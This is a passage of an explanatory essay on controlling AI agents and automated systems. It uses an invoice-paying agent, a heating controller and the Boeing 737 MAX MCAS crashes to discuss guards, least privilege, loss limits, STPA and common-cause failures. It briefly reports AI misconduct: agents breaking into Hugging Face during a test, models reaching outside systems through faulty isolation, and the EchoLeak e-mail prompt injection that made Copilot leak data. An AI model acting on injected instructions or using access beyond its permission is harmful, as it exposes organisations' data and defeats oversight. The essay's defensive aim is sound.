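Wang chose failures that a system can hardly survive without the missing feature, which makes the two results of 100 points less surprising. Those results were the same for all three models, which shows that a better model is no substitute for the feature. Looking up the outcome reduced wrong claims by 47.9 points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen, but made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported uncertain outcomes cautiously.

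Wang caused every failure on purpose, so the figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice. Most of the services were also simulated. When Wang repeated the safety tests on a persistent database, the weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes, and the stronger ones produced none.

A tool can also report success for an action that doesn't succeed. A payment tool might return "OK" when the bank receives a request, so the agent records the invoice as paid, but an hour later the bank rejects the request because the account is empty. In a smaller test, Wang used tasks that the service had only partly completed while its reply overstated the result. Looking up the real state increased how often the model's final claim was correct by 51.9 percentage points over 27 pairs. The lookup has to read the effect itself, in this case the bank's list of completed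 payments, because querying the payment tool again would add no information.

### When no available action fits

The heating controller can fail even when its thermometer works, its target is right and its program is correct. In the room formula, a heater that runs all the time keeps the room 25 degrees warmer than the outside, so the room settles at 15 degrees when it is minus 10 outside. On a summer day at 30 degrees, the controller keeps the heater off and the room still climbs to 30, because the system has no way to cool it.

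The psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated the general rule in the 1950s as the law of requisite variety. In its popular form, it says that a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter. If it responds in the same way to two different disturbances, the results will differ, so at least one of them will be wrong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the formula

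V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V measures variety, the logarithm of the number of possibilities. D stands for the disturbances, R for the controller's responses and E for the results. K is the variety that something other than the controller absorbs.

Suppose invoices arrive with eight kinds of problem, such as damaged goods, a missing order or a changed account number, and each needs its own response. If the agent can only pay or refuse, it must give the same response to at least four of the eight kinds, and those four will have different results from one another. The formula gives the same answer. If we count in powers of two and set K to 0, V(D) is 3 because 2³ = 8, and V(R) is 1 because 2¹ = 2. V(E) is therefore at least 2, which means at least four different results where the company wanted one. With eight responses, the minimum falls to one result.

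The popular form leaves out K, and Principia Cybernetica Web warns that this form does not hold in general. A bacterium can only make its random movements faster or slower, yet it finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The heating controller also has only two responses, but it copes with any outside temperature from about minus 5 to 20 degrees. The room changes temperature slowly, and the controller can combine its two responses into many sequences.

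A system also has to recognise which problem it faces. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies Ashby's law to language-model agents and concludes that an agent's control is limited by whichever is smaller, its range of responses or the range of situations it can tell apart. The paper's argument is theoretical, without experiments. It adds that a large set of actions burdens the agent, which has to choose among them. Developers can reduce this burden. In the interface experiments, Wang gave models short descriptions of up to 1,000 tools and the full details only on request. This saved about 4,000 tokens on average, and the models found the right tool at least as often.

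The response a system lacks is often a way to stop. If Valdemar's battery ran low during a drive, the robot might keep moving away from its charging station until the drive ended, because the model could check for events only between actions. Lima and colleagues suggest making long actions cancellable or dividing them into shorter ones. Pausing, cancelling and asking a person give a system more responses without giving it much power to do damage, so Ashby's law doesn't justify giving an agent every tool a company has.

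### More authority than the task needs

Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. In Nowaczyk's imagined vehicle fleet, some of the agent's tools can only read measurements and others can only run simulations. The tools that change a vehicle accept only reversible, capped settings.

The invoice agent needs to read the mailbox and the supplier list, but it does not need to delete messages or change the list. The company should set these limits on the accounts that the harness uses, so that the mail server rejects any request to delete a message. Writing "Do not delete messages" in the agent's instructions would still leave it able to delete them. Limiting the accounts in this way, known as least privilege, has the drawback that an employee now has to correct every misspelt address in the supplier list.

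Permissions also need checking in combination. Reading confidential order records is harmless on its own, and so is sending e-mails to anyone. An agent that can do both can e-mail the records to a competitor. The company can prevent this by letting the agent e-mail only company staff.

Some actions have side effects that their names don't suggest. Opening a supplier's complaint may mark the e-mail as read, and an employee who checks only unread messages will then miss it. The robot Mobipick has to turn its arm to see a table, and if it is carrying a full box, the contents fall out. Lima and colleagues had described this problem in the model's instructions, and in their test the robot looked at the destination table before fetching the box. If they had assumed that observing is always safe and left out the warning, the robot would have dropped a multimeter.

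A system's access can also be wider than its owners believe, because of an old password, a forgotten shared folder or a wrong network setting. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that test systems with unintended internet access had let the company's models reach the real systems of three organisations. Owners can look for such gaps by using the system's own account to try to reach everything that should be off limits. They need to repeat the test whenever the network or the permissions change.

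### Physical and digital interfaces compared

| | Physical interface | Digital interface |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | an arm takes seconds to move, and a room takes longer to warm | a program can act thousands of times a second |
| Reversibility | a warm room cools down again, but a broken vase stays broken | a backup restores a deleted file, but nobody can unsend a letter that the recipient has read |
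| Copying | every additional robot costs money and takes up space | one program can quickly run as a thousand copies |
| Natural limits | power, reach, weight and battery charge | mostly limits that somebody has set, such as an account balance |

A person can step in only if the system acts slowly enough. Mobipick's user had time to press the emergency stop before the arm hit the table. Knight Capital's software made nearly 1,500 trades a second, so only an automatic limit could have stopped it early. Some systems also have natural limits. The heater can't warm the room by more than 25 degrees, whatever its program does, but a payment program has no such limit unless somebody builds one in.

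Developers are now connecting language-model agents to physical equipment, which combines the two kinds of interface. Anthropic has released an early version of its Model Hardware Standard to an initial group of laboratories and manufacturers. The standard gives every device the same basic commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. Each device also has a file listing what it can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives limits on a robot arm's speed and angles as an example.

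When a laboratory device has to react faster than a language model can produce its next output, the agent writes a script that runs by itself. Anthropic's Claude learned to align a laser by moving it a little, checking the result through a camera and trying again, and then turned the procedure into a single command. The enforced limits matter more while such a script runs, because the model no longer checks each step.

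The agent may also misdiagnose physical problems. At the biotechnology company Genentech, foaming protein samples caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to recognise that the problem was physical rather than a software bug.

### How a guard works

A guard compares each proposed action with a simple description of what is safe. Suppose the owner of the heated room decides it must never be warmer than 25 degrees, but somebody has mistyped the controller's target as 200. A guard with its own thermometer sits between the controller and the heater switch.

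1. The controller proposes to switch the heater on.
2. The guard reads the room temperature T and predicts the next one with the room formula. With the heater on and 5 degrees outside, it is 0.9T + 3.
3. If the prediction is 25 degrees or less, the guard passes the command on.
4. If the prediction is higher, the guard sends "off" instead.

At 24 degrees the prediction is 24.6, so the heater may run. At 24.7 the prediction is 25.2, so the guard switches the heater off and the room cools to 22.7. The room is still warmer than the intended 20 degrees, which the guard has no information about, but it never exceeds 25. The guard does this without detecting the typing error, and it would work just as well if the cause were a bug in the controller's program.

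This guarantee requires the fallback to be safe wherever the guard might use it. That is true here because switching the heater off at any temperature up to 25 leaves the room at 23 or below. If it is 30 degrees outside, however, the room passes 25 even with the heater off. The guarantee also requires the guard's model to be accurate enough. If it is really 15 degrees outside, every prediction is 1 degree too low, and the room could reach 26. The owner can allow for this error by having the guard block any heating that it predicts would take the room above 24.

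Safe states are much harder to describe on a street. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a self-driving car with an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if it strays. A guard for the car needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the same learned model that steers the car, it can't detect a pedestrian who is missing from that model.

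A simpler guard, such as automatic emergency braking, avoids that dependence but covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. They also suggest changing the task so that a simple guard is enough. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. In Europe, guards that themselves rely on AI will face legal requirements from 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation starts to cover AI-based safety functions, according to The Next Web.

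Guards can also cause harm. An unnecessary emergency stop can cause a crash, and a payment guard that holds too many valid invoices will cost the company late fees. Doing nothing is a common fallback that is not always safe, since a car that stops on a motorway is in danger. In the vehicle fleet, Nowaczyk lets the system reduce an overheating vehicle's power when a simulation predicts too much risk. If data is missing or contradictory, the system takes no action and calls a person.

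A guard that only checks commands can't help when the heater is stuck on, because the heater no longer responds to them. Cutting the heat then takes a physical interlock, a device that makes a dangerous action impossible under certain conditions. For example, a metal strip in the heater's power supply can bend as it warms and break the circuit, whatever the software does. Mobipick's emergency stop also works independently of the model. It triggered automatically when a cable on the arm became too tight as the robot grasped a bottle, and the task continued after a person intervened.

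### Approval before irreversible actions

Asking a person to approve every action would defeat the purpose of an autonomous system, so companies usually reserve approval for actions they can't undo. Wang divides operations into read-only, reversible, compensatable and irreversible ones. "Compensatable" means a later action can make up for the effect, as a refund does.

The name of a tool doesn't always show which of these applies. If the invoice agent pays a regular supplier twice, the supplier will refund the money. If the agent uses the same tool to pay into a criminal's account, the company may never recover the money. It therefore makes sense to require approval for payments to new accounts as well as for large ones. If only 4 of the day's 100 invoices fall into these groups, an employee has time to phone the suppliers.

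The employee should see the account number and the amount that the bank will receive, not the model's summary of them. The software must then carry out exactly what the employee approved, and only if nothing relevant has changed. If the supplier cancels the invoice between the approval and the payment, the approval is no longer valid. The stronger interfaces in Wang's experiment checked for such changes before acting, and so often refused actions that would have been unsafe.

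A delay can sometimes replace an approval. If the bank holds payments to new accounts for a day, an employee can cancel a mistaken payment before the money leaves. This only helps if someone checks the held payments during that day.

### A limit on the invoice agent's losses

With limits on its payments, the company can calculate the most it could lose without knowing what might go wrong. Suppose it gives the agent a separate dollar account for small bills and sends all larger invoices to an employee. The bank accepts at most $500 per payment and 20 payments per hour from this account. An employee checks the bank's own list of payments often enough to discover a fault and block the account within 3 hours. The largest possible loss is then

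$500 × 20 × 3 = $30,000

This holds even if the invoices are forged, the instruction is badly worded, or an attacker controls the model completely. Splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around the control, because the hourly limit counts each of them. The company also doesn't need to estimate how often the model makes mistakes, which would take many tests.

If the bank counts payments by the clock hour, a fault that starts at 9:59 can cause 20 payments before 10:00, 40 more by noon and another 20 just after it, a total of 80 payments and $40,000 in little more than two hours. The bank can prevent this by counting the payments in the last 60 minutes instead. A weekend can raise the possible loss even more, to $630,000, if nobody checks the list between 6 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday, because the fault can then run for 63 hours instead of 3. The simplest remedy is to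 keep little money in the account. With a balance of $20,000, no overdraft and no automatic top-up, the agent can't lose more than $20,000, however late the employee arrives.

The bank, or some other system that the agent can't change, has to enforce the limits. Even a limit in the harness fails if the harness has a bug or the agent can edit its files. The limits must also apply to the account as a whole. If each running copy of the agent has its own allowance of 20 payments an hour, ten copies can lose $300,000 in 3 hours.

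Finally, the limits have to cover every route by which the agent can spend money. A company card saved in a web browser or permission to set up direct debits would give it another route. The tool for writing to staff is a less obvious one. If the agent asks an employee to transfer $50,000 urgently and the employee does so from the main account, the bank's limits on the agent's account don't apply.

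## Accidents that involve several parts at once

If the agent persuades an employee to transfer $50,000, the agent has sent a false request and the employee has acted on it without checking. Many serious accidents happen only when failures combine like this. Investigators have documented the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in enough detail to test whether the four parts help explain them.

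### The 737 MAX and its trim function

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the ATSB, the Australian agency that assisted the investigation. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed a few minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. Most of the technical details below come from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash.

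Boeing had given the 737 MAX new engines, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air). If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Under certification rules, the control column must not become easier to pull as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing's tests suggested that the new engines would cause this problem, so it added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). MCAS also made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

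MCAS is automatic in the narrower sense, but it has all four parts. Its input data include the angle of attack, speed and wing flap position. Its goal is to make the control column harder to pull at high angles of attack. Its code compares the angle with a threshold that depends on speed. Its interface includes a motor that tilts the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

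### What happened on the Lion Air flight

The aircraft had two angle sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. It used the left sensor on the first flight after power-up, so it used that one on flight 610, the first flight of the day. Mechanics had installed the left sensor the day before, and it read 21 degrees higher than the right one. KNKT concluded that a repair firm had miscalibrated the left sensor.

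When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on their control wheels. But using the switches also reset MCAS, which gave another nose-down command if the angle reading was still too high five seconds later. Boeing had assumed that pilots would undo each movement completely.

Boeing originally limited MCAS's movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. It later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where the limit was 2.5 degrees. Its simulator tests of a false activation covered only the 0.6-degree movement. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they assumed the pilots would correct each one.

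MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command of 2.5 degrees takes about 9 seconds. If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each command, the error grows by half a degree each time and reaches 3 degrees after six commands. If the pilot only taps the switches, MCAS resets with almost nothing corrected, and two full commands move the stabiliser through nearly 5 degrees of its total range of about 17.

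The flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS. The pilots also had to deal with conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning that shook the control column. The captain pulled back on the column within 2 seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been pushing the nose down for 10 seconds. He kept the altitude under control through repeated activations, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed. The first officer's trim inputs were too small. Eventually, one of the pilots was pulling with a force of 103 pounds, above the 75-pound regulatory limit for a short two-handed effort, and the aircraft was still losing altitude.

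Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving, and the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor. The crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the shaking control column or the stabiliser moving by itself, so the mechanics looked for a different fault and the next crew had no warning.

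### One change at each part

| Part | Weakness | Change that might have prevented the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | one sensor, reading 21 degrees too high | compare both sensors, and keep MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more |
| Goal | a heavier column at high angles, with no rule about leaving the pilots in control | require that the pilots can always hold the nose up by pulling the column |
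| Code | a new command after each reset | allow one command for each high-angle event |
| Interface | movements of up to 2.5 degrees, and no warning that the sensors disagreed | a lower limit and a working warning |

Boeing's redesign after the crashes included every change in the table except a return to the fixed 0.6-degree limit. Comparing the sensors would have been the most reliable of the four changes, because the 21-degree difference between them would have kept MCAS off for the whole flight. Allowing only one command would have stopped the error from growing. The old limit would have given the pilots more time, but five commands of 0.6 degrees would still have moved the stabiliser nearly 3 degrees if the pilots had only tapped the switches in between.

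The warning was missing because of a software error. The MAX should have displayed a message whenever its angle sensors disagreed, but the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which about 20% of airlines had bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to fix it in 2020. The message could have led the mechanics to the faulty sensor the night before the crash, though it would not have told the pilots what to do.

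The goal and the interface also affected each other. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the motor from pushing the nose down. To serve its goal, MCAS has to work while a pilot is pulling the nose up, so Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active, which took away the pilots' most instinctive defence.

### What falls outside the four parts

KNKT lists nine contributing factors, and only three mainly concern the machine: the reliance on one sensor, that sensor's miscalibration and the missing warning. The other six, which include the manuals, the incomplete log and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, mostly concern people and organisations. Dividing the system into four parts therefore helps locate the technical faults, but it doesn't explain why they were still present on the day of the flight.

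Boeing's safety analysis, for example, classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "hazardous". A major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one has to be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that angle sensors on the MAX had failed about once per million hours. That rate was easily low enough for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. The estimate is very rough because it rests on a single failure. Across all 737s, Boeing had counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from angle sensors, in more than 240 million hours, or about one in 10 million, which is right at the hazardous limit. A stricter classification would also have required a detailed fault analysis, which could have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

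The second crash followed the same pattern. Ethiopia's transport minister said that the left angle sensor failed immediately after take-off, according to the Ethiopian news agency ENA (2022). The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives the probable cause as repeated MCAS commands due to false angle data.

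US investigators at the NTSB thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the pilots' performance. The Ethiopian bureau had left the NTSB's comments out, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). It later added further objections (NTSB, 2023). French investigators also criticized the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), though neither agency disputed Boeing's role.

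The disagreement affects which remedy seems sufficient. On 6 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin stressing the procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The US aviation regulator issued an emergency directive the next day. The new software was not ready, so the aircraft still relied on one sensor and could repeat its commands. Whatever the Ethiopian pilots could have done better, reminding crews of the procedure did not prevent a second crash.

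### Inadequate control with nothing broken

On the Lion Air flight, MCAS followed its specification, the motor moved as commanded, and the design had met all certification requirements. An engineer looking for broken components would have found little wrong apart from the sensor and the missing warning. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed a theory for such accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when no person or mechanism keeps a system within safe limits, which is possible even if every component works as intended. For example, the heated room became cold when a technician replaced a faulty thermometer with a good one.

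The method for finding such problems in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe in four steps. Applied to the invoice agent, they are:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The company could lose money, and the hazard is a payment that it doesn't owe.
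2. Map who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. The agent controls payments, and an employee supervises the agent using the bank's list of payments.
3. For each action, work out how it could be unsafe.
4. Look for the causes of each unsafe action.

The third step uses four kinds of unsafe control action. In the examples below, every component works correctly.

| Kind | Invoice agent | Cause |
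|---|---|---|
| Absent | fails to pay a valid invoice | the supplier sent it to an address that the agent doesn't read |
| Wrong | pays for chairs that the company has returned | the warehouse records returns in a system that the agent can't access |
| Mistimed | pays in full on the day the invoice arrives | the supplier's credit note for broken chairs comes a day later |
| Wrong duration | keeps a monthly rent payment running after the lease ends | nobody gave the agent the end date |

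Preventing one kind of accident can cause another. If the agent waits until the due date before paying, credit notes have more time to arrive, but a short bank outage can then make the payment late. The company might pay three days before the due date, which leaves some time both for credit notes to arrive and for an outage to end.

The same questions apply to people. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS gave commands that were wrong for the real situation. The first officer's trim corrections were too short, and neither pilot cut the power to the motor. STPA treats the pilots' responses as unsafe actions too, and looks for their causes in what the pilots knew, what the aircraft showed them and how much else they had to do.

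### When people control the AI

Barrett and colleagues extended STPA with a list of causes specific to AI. They studied a simple arrangement in which people supervise a process that contains an AI system. In this arrangement, the employee controls the invoice agent and can change its instruction or block its account.

Some of the causes lie with the supervisor. A company may know that it should switch an agent off but depend on it too heavily to do so. It may relax its checks after a year without accidents, even though it was only lucky. The supervisor may also be too slow to keep up with the agent.

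A supervisor's mistaken beliefs about the AI can also cause accidents. The supervisor may be wrong about what training rewarded, or may assume that the agent behaves at work as it did in tests. Underestimating the agent's abilities can lead to weak controls, and overestimating them can lead the company to give it tasks it can't do. The AI may also fail to carry out a command, though this isn't always a fault, since a command based on outdated information could be dangerous.

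Barrett and colleagues derived their list by reasoning about the arrangement rather than counting accidents, so readers can use it to decide what to check but not to judge which causes are common. Their only worked example is an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages. They did not compare their method with others, and they warn that no method can guarantee finding every hazard.

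The four-part list also leaves out systems with several interacting agents and has no entry for communication among them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. METR (August 2026) points to the test's scoring, failed isolation and communication among the agents.

### Tracing a failure from layer to layer

STPA identifies dangerous actions but doesn't estimate how large each risk is. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) try to do both in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*. They divide a system into seven layers: physical state, sensors, data, computation, actuators, environment and time. A layer can fail through corruption, delay, omission, replay of old information or misuse of its connection to another layer. A failure path lists these failures in order.

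In one of the two examples, a warehouse robot receives a false sensor reading. The reading corrupts the robot's data and delays its decision, so it misses its deadline for stopping and moves unsafely. In the other, a corrupted document misleads a bank's loan agent, the review comes too late, and the error spreads to the work of others.

Each path receives a risk score:

risk = F × Rᵢ × E × S × A / K

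F is how often the threat occurs, Rᵢ is how easily it can reach the system, E is how easy the weakness is to exploit, S is how severe the final result would be, and A is how much the failure spreads. K measures the controls by dividing the probability of a catastrophe without them by the probability with them. For the robot, K is 1.527 and the probability with controls is 50.6%, so it would be about 77% without them. Both figures come from simulations that begin with a failure and run for three quarters of a second.

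The robot's total score is about 2.56 million and the bank agent's about 0.97 million, a ratio of 2.65. Karim and colleagues say that the scores, which have no units, are useful only for comparisons. But this comparison depends mostly on two assumed values. The robot's severity is assumed to be twice the bank agent's, and its amplification is assumed to be 1.65 instead of 1.25, which together give a ratio of 2.64. The method is therefore more useful for comparing controls on one path than for deciding which of two very different systems is more dangerous.

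A path also shows the order of events, which a list of parts does not. For the Lion Air flight, the path would run from the sensor through the data and the computation to the stabiliser. It would show less clearly how the error grew, because that happened over many passes through the same loop. Karim and colleagues give time its own layer, which suits MCAS and its five-second delay, but they place the system's mission in the environment layer with human oversight. A badly chosen goal is therefore easier to overlook than in the four-part list.

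### Sorting the causes of an agent incident

Ezell and colleagues start from the other end, with an incident that has already happened. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- System factors come from development. They include training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
- Contextual factors come from the particular situation, and have three subgroups: the task, the tools and the information available.
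- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term as a label and do not assume that a model thinks as a person does.

The three contextual subgroups correspond closely to the goal, the interface and the input data. Most system factors concern the code, but a reward function is a system factor that also expresses a goal. Ezell and colleagues allow such overlaps and recommend choosing the category that helps most in finding a remedy.

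The type of cognitive error shows more precisely where a run went wrong. Suppose the invoice agent pays the full price for the broken chairs. If it never opened the supplier's letter, it made an error of observation. If it opened the letter but took it for an advertisement, it made an error of understanding. It may also have summarised the damage correctly and then decided to pay in full. Better document handling would help if the agent never opened the letter, but a clearer instruction would help more if it understood the damage and paid anyway.

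EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how hard it is to sort failures by part without internal records. Researchers found that an e-mail with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The public information shows that the attack came by e-mail and that the filters failed, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or distinguished it and followed it anyway.

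Neither method has yet been shown to prevent accidents. Karim and colleagues used imagined systems with assumed values, and Ezell and colleagues analysed EchoLeak using only public information. For now, the failure paths mainly help compare controls before a system goes into service, and the three groups of causes mainly help organise an investigation after an accident.

### The records an investigator needs

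Ezell and colleagues also list the information that would allow an investigator to test each possible cause. Sorted by the four parts, the main items are:

| Part | Records | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | everything the system received, with times and sources, and documentation of its training data | whether the information was false, late or misleading |
| Goal | the developer's instructions, the user's request, the training rewards and all later changes | what the system was supposed to do at that moment |
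| Code | exact versions of the model and harness, their settings, the model's written reasoning and a log for each component | which component produced the mistake |
| Interface | tool versions, permissions, every request and reply, errors, and the state of each tool before and after | what the action changed, and who had allowed it |

The Lion Air investigation also needed records from outside the aircraft. The mechanic who installed the angle sensor did not write down the values from the installation test, so KNKT could not determine whether he had done the test properly. For the invoice agent, such records would show who changed the supplier list, who approved a payment and which warnings the employees saw. Knight Capital's warning e-mails were on record, but an investigator also needs to know whether anyone was supposed to read them.

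Logs are useful only if they still exist when somebody discovers the problem. In 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if they violated its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with some business customers to store nothing. If the invoice agent pays a criminal and the real supplier sends a reminder six weeks later, the developer may already have deleted its copy. The company using the agent can keep its own logs for longer, but they contain bank details and private messages. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting shortened logs in incident reports and giving investigators the complete ones on request.

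Investigators also need to be cautious about a model's written reasoning, because it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision. With the stored inputs and the exact software versions, they can rerun the case with a simulated bank and change one part at a time. If the agent pays the criminal in 18 of 20 runs with the original e-mail, but in none of 20 runs without a particular sentence, that sentence very probably contributed to the payment, whatever reasons the model gave.

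## Choosing which part to control

Suppose the reruns show that one sentence in the e-mail led the agent to pay the criminal. The company could filter such sentences out of the mailbox, reword the instruction, switch to a better model or restrict which accounts the bank will pay. Each option changes a different part of the system, and a small company can't do all four well.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sorts controls in a similar way. It groups the measures for each risk under data, the AI component, its embedding in other software, and operation, but has no separate group for the goal.

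### Five questions about each part

| Question | Input data | Goal | Code | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the controller know? | what the true data would look like | what the owner wants, even in cases nobody has thought of | how the program or model behaves on untried inputs | which actions are unacceptable |
| How fast does it work? | at the next input, or after retraining | at the next run, or after retraining | hours for a program, often weeks for a model | before the next action |
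| Who can apply it? | the company, or the model developer for training data | the user, the company and the model developer | the company for the harness, the model developer for the weights | the company and the owner of the affected service |
| Does it still work if another part fails? | rarely | rarely | sometimes | usually |
| What useful behaviour does it cost? | handling of unusual but genuine inputs | little, unless new wording makes the agent too cautious | abilities that retraining happens to weaken | unusual but correct actions |

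Controlling the interface takes little knowledge only when the control is crude. A company can cap payments at $500 if it knows how much it can afford to lose, but to block payments to the wrong account it has to know the right one, so the control depends on the supplier list, which is input data. The more precisely a control picks out bad actions, the more it relies on the other parts. This is why the table has "usually" rather than "always" for the interface.

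Anyone can reword the goal in a minute, but finding out whether the new wording helps takes much longer. If suppliers write about broken furniture twice a month, the company needs many months to see how the agent handles such letters, unless it writes test cases.

Good data and a good instruction rarely help when another part fails, because the model still has to read the data correctly and follow the instruction. The rating for code is "sometimes" because code includes both hand-written checks and the model. A hand-written check that compares two account numbers works whatever the model proposes, but even an excellent model can't tell that a plausible supplier list is false.

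The last row involves a distinction that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws between what a system can do and what it will do. The bank's refusal to pay new accounts changes what the agent can do, while a line in the instruction changes only what it will do. The refusal is more dependable, but it also blocks payments to every genuine new supplier, including those the agent would have judged correctly.

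An interface control limits damage without making the system better at its task. If the agent misreads one invoice in ten, a payment limit keeps the losses small, but those invoices still go unpaid or are paid incorrectly. So it makes sense to start at the interface when an error would be rare but very damaging, and to repair the faulty part when errors are frequent but minor.

### Layers and shared causes

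A company can also control several parts at once, so that one control catches what another misses. Suppose two checks each miss 1 forged invoice in 100. If their misses are independent, both checks miss only 1 forged invoice in 10,000.

Checks often fail together, however, as three thermometers above the same radiator would. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of such failures, and the first guideline on modelling them dates from 1975. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains a simple way to estimate their effect, which assigns a share β of each component's failures to the shared cause and treats the rest as independent. If each check misses a share q of the forged invoices, both miss

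βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. Although only a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, the pair is almost eleven times as likely to miss as simple multiplication suggests.

A third check with the same weakness hardly helps. The last term becomes ((1 − β)q)³, and the result improves from 1 in 925 to about 1 in 999. No number of such checks can do better than 1 in 1,000, because the shared cause makes them all fail together. Keeping two checks and halving β to 5% gives about 1 in 1,700.

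Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, who study software in digital control systems, describe a common-cause failure as needing both a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link through which the cause reaches several components. For the invoice agent, the cause might be a model's tendency to trust official-looking letterheads, and the link might be that both checks run on that model. Other links are easier to overlook:

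- Both checks read the same e-mail, so one hidden sentence may mislead two different models.
- Both take the account number from the same supplier list.
- Both apply the same written policy, which defines "valid" badly.
- One administrator's password can switch both off.

Buying the second check's model from another developer helps less than one might expect. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each had been right only half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong on about 1 question in 33,000. Very hard questions probably explain some of the difference, but a forgery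 that is very hard to detect would likewise defeat several checks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means the errors rose and fell in exact proportion. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong. The paper also suggests that overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar model designs contribute.

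Even a different kind of AI may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading text. The language models made nearly all the same confident errors as the main decision model, though the experiment could not establish why.

None of these studies tested checks on an agent's payments, so they don't give a value of β for the invoice agent. But they suggest that the company should choose a second check that works on a different principle. One option is a short program that compares the account number with one that an employee confirmed by telephone. Such a program has much less in common with a language model than another language model does.

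Every layer also adds false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 invoices are forged and each check wrongly holds 2% of the valid ones. One check holds about 200 valid invoices. Two checks hold about 396 if their false alarms are independent, because either one can stop a payment. With the shared cause above, the second check prevents an average of 0.09 forged payments, which saves about 107 euros at 1,200 euros per payment. An employee who needs 5 minutes per held invoice spends an extra 16 hours reviewing them. The second check is not worth having for payments of this size, but it would save about 107,000 euros for the same work if each payment were 1.2 million euros.

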